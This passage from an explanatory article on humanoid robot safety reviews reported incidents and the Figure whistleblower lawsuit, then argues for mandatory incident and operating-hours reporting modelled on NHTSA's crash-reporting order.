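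| Robot strikes people at a workplace, location unconfirmed | Blows, no serious injuries reported | Unknown, even the model |

Infobae attributes such incidents in general to technical faults or programming errors but cites no investigation. The explanation is plausible but too vague to help prevent further incidents, because a faulty balance controller and a dance routine started too close to the audience need different fixes.

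Infobae's list includes one better-documented case, which did not involve a humanoid. In 2021 a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer at Tesla's factory in Texas, although the accident became widely known only in 2023. An injury report filed with the authorities recorded a cut to his left hand. Somebody had forgotten to switch off one of three robots, which is known because the cause had to be recorded in an official report.

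None of these incidents contradicts the makers' statement in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injury. But that statement depends on what a maker counts as serious and on whether anyone tells the maker about an injury. A shop that bought its robot from a reseller might not report one to the maker.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Information about danger can also stay inside a company. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The allegation about forces that could fracture a skull comes from this lawsuit and concerns the Figure 02, the model used at BMW.

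Gruendel also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, in the month it closed a large funding round. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure replied that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it would discredit in court. The claims remain allegations, as these reports date from the first days of the case, before either side had to prove anything.

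Gruendel says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash into a steel refrigerator door, but accounts differ even on its depth. Thubron gives a quarter of an inch, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives three quarters. The original test records would settle this, and a trial might make them public. But a lawsuit is a slow way to learn about a hazard, and it only happens if an employee is willing to risk their career.

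If Gruendel is right, the person responsible for safety could warn Figure's executives but not stop them, whereas Figure's account is that it removed an engineer who was doing the job badly. A safety gate needs to work in either case. One way to do this is to require a second reviewer from outside the company before anyone can overrule or replace the person who runs the gate.

### From videos to a rate

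Infobae, Khaama Press and Mint together describe seven or eight incidents with humanoids, depending on whether the two reports about a child concern the same event. If there were eight, and the robots at shows, shops and test sites had worked 10,000 hours in total, the rate would be one incident per 1,250 hours. If they had worked 10 million hours, it would be one per 1.25 million. If only one incident in 50 ends up online, there were 400, or one every 25 hours if the robots worked 10,000 hours. The same reports are therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 50,000.

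The clips are also a poor sample of the causes, because people are more likely to film and post a humanoid dancing or kicking than one that falls onto an empty pallet at night. Records of such falls would be more useful for judging the danger to a worker who might have been standing there.

Since 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report car crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. Without these reports, IIHS could not have checked Waymo's record independently. NHTSA can also punish omissions. In 2024 it fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging of the pedestrian out of its crash reports.

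The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so researchers need mileage data from elsewhere to calculate a crash rate. It also covers crashes but not near misses, which makes it better for measuring harm than for giving early warning.

Existing American rules require companies to report few of the incidents a humanoid might cause. Employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay within 24. Nobody would have to report a 129 kg robot that fell half a metre from a worker without injuring anyone. Companies that sell home robots must tell the consumer safety agency about defects that could create a substantial hazard, but the agency keeps most of those reports confidential.

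A reporting rule for humanoids could borrow from the one for cars and fix its weaknesses. Companies would report every fall with a person within 3 m, every unintended contact, and every case in which a robot failed to react to somebody who was too close. Each report would include the model, the software version, the load and whether an operator was in control. Every month, even if there were no incidents, companies would also report operating hours and encounters with people. A robot that fails to detect a person won't log the failure, so reports from workplaces with cameras would be more complete than those from homes. A regulator should therefore not conclude that home robots are safer because they have fewer reported incidents.

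### Should the gates be binding?

Franklin says that standards aren't law but that the market makes companies comply, because customers and regulators ask for certificates. This is believable for a car factory with a safety department, but much less so for a shop that wants a robot to attract customers, or for the organiser of a show. Several of the recent incidents happened in such places, where the people at risk, such as a child in the front row, aren't the buyers and so can't ask for a certificate.

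Timing is another reason for binding rules. Digit 5 is due to go on general sale before the ISO standard exists, and Agility's large order gives both companies a reason to keep to the schedule. A maker that waits for better evidence may lose business to one that doesn't. A legal requirement that applied to all makers would reduce that disadvantage.

The case against early rules is strongest for rules that prescribe a design. A law that copied the usual emergency stop from factory arms would have made every humanoid cut its power at once and fall. A rule that robots must sit down when people approach would suit Digit 5 but endanger people near a robot holding hot oil. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes how the ISO group tries to avoid prescribing designs by defining safe outcomes and leaving the method to manufacturers. Novanta, which supplies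 the robotics industry, says that taking part gives it an early view of where regulation is going. Agility, whose engineer leads the project, benefits in the same way. If governments made the resulting standard compulsory too soon, they might turn the current leaders' solutions into an obstacle for everyone else.

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but Agility went from its third generation of Digit to its fifth in about three years. Strict numerical targets can also cause problems. A law that required 3 million clean hours before a robot left its workcell would exclude small companies with light, slow robots, and might favour a large fleet of heavy ones.

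These are good objections to fixing a stopping method or a single number of hours in law. They are much weaker objections to requiring a company to declare its operating conditions, set its tolerated accident rate in advance, have an outsider review the evidence, and report what happens afterwards. The makers of a wheeled robot, a padded biped and a 129 kg warehouse machine could each meet those duties in different ways. Agility Robotics told the US Senate that "we owe the general public a solid safety argument backed by data", but it hasn't published the fall and detection figures that such an argument would need. A legal duty to report could start before 2028, because companies can count falls without agreeing on how a humanoid should be built.
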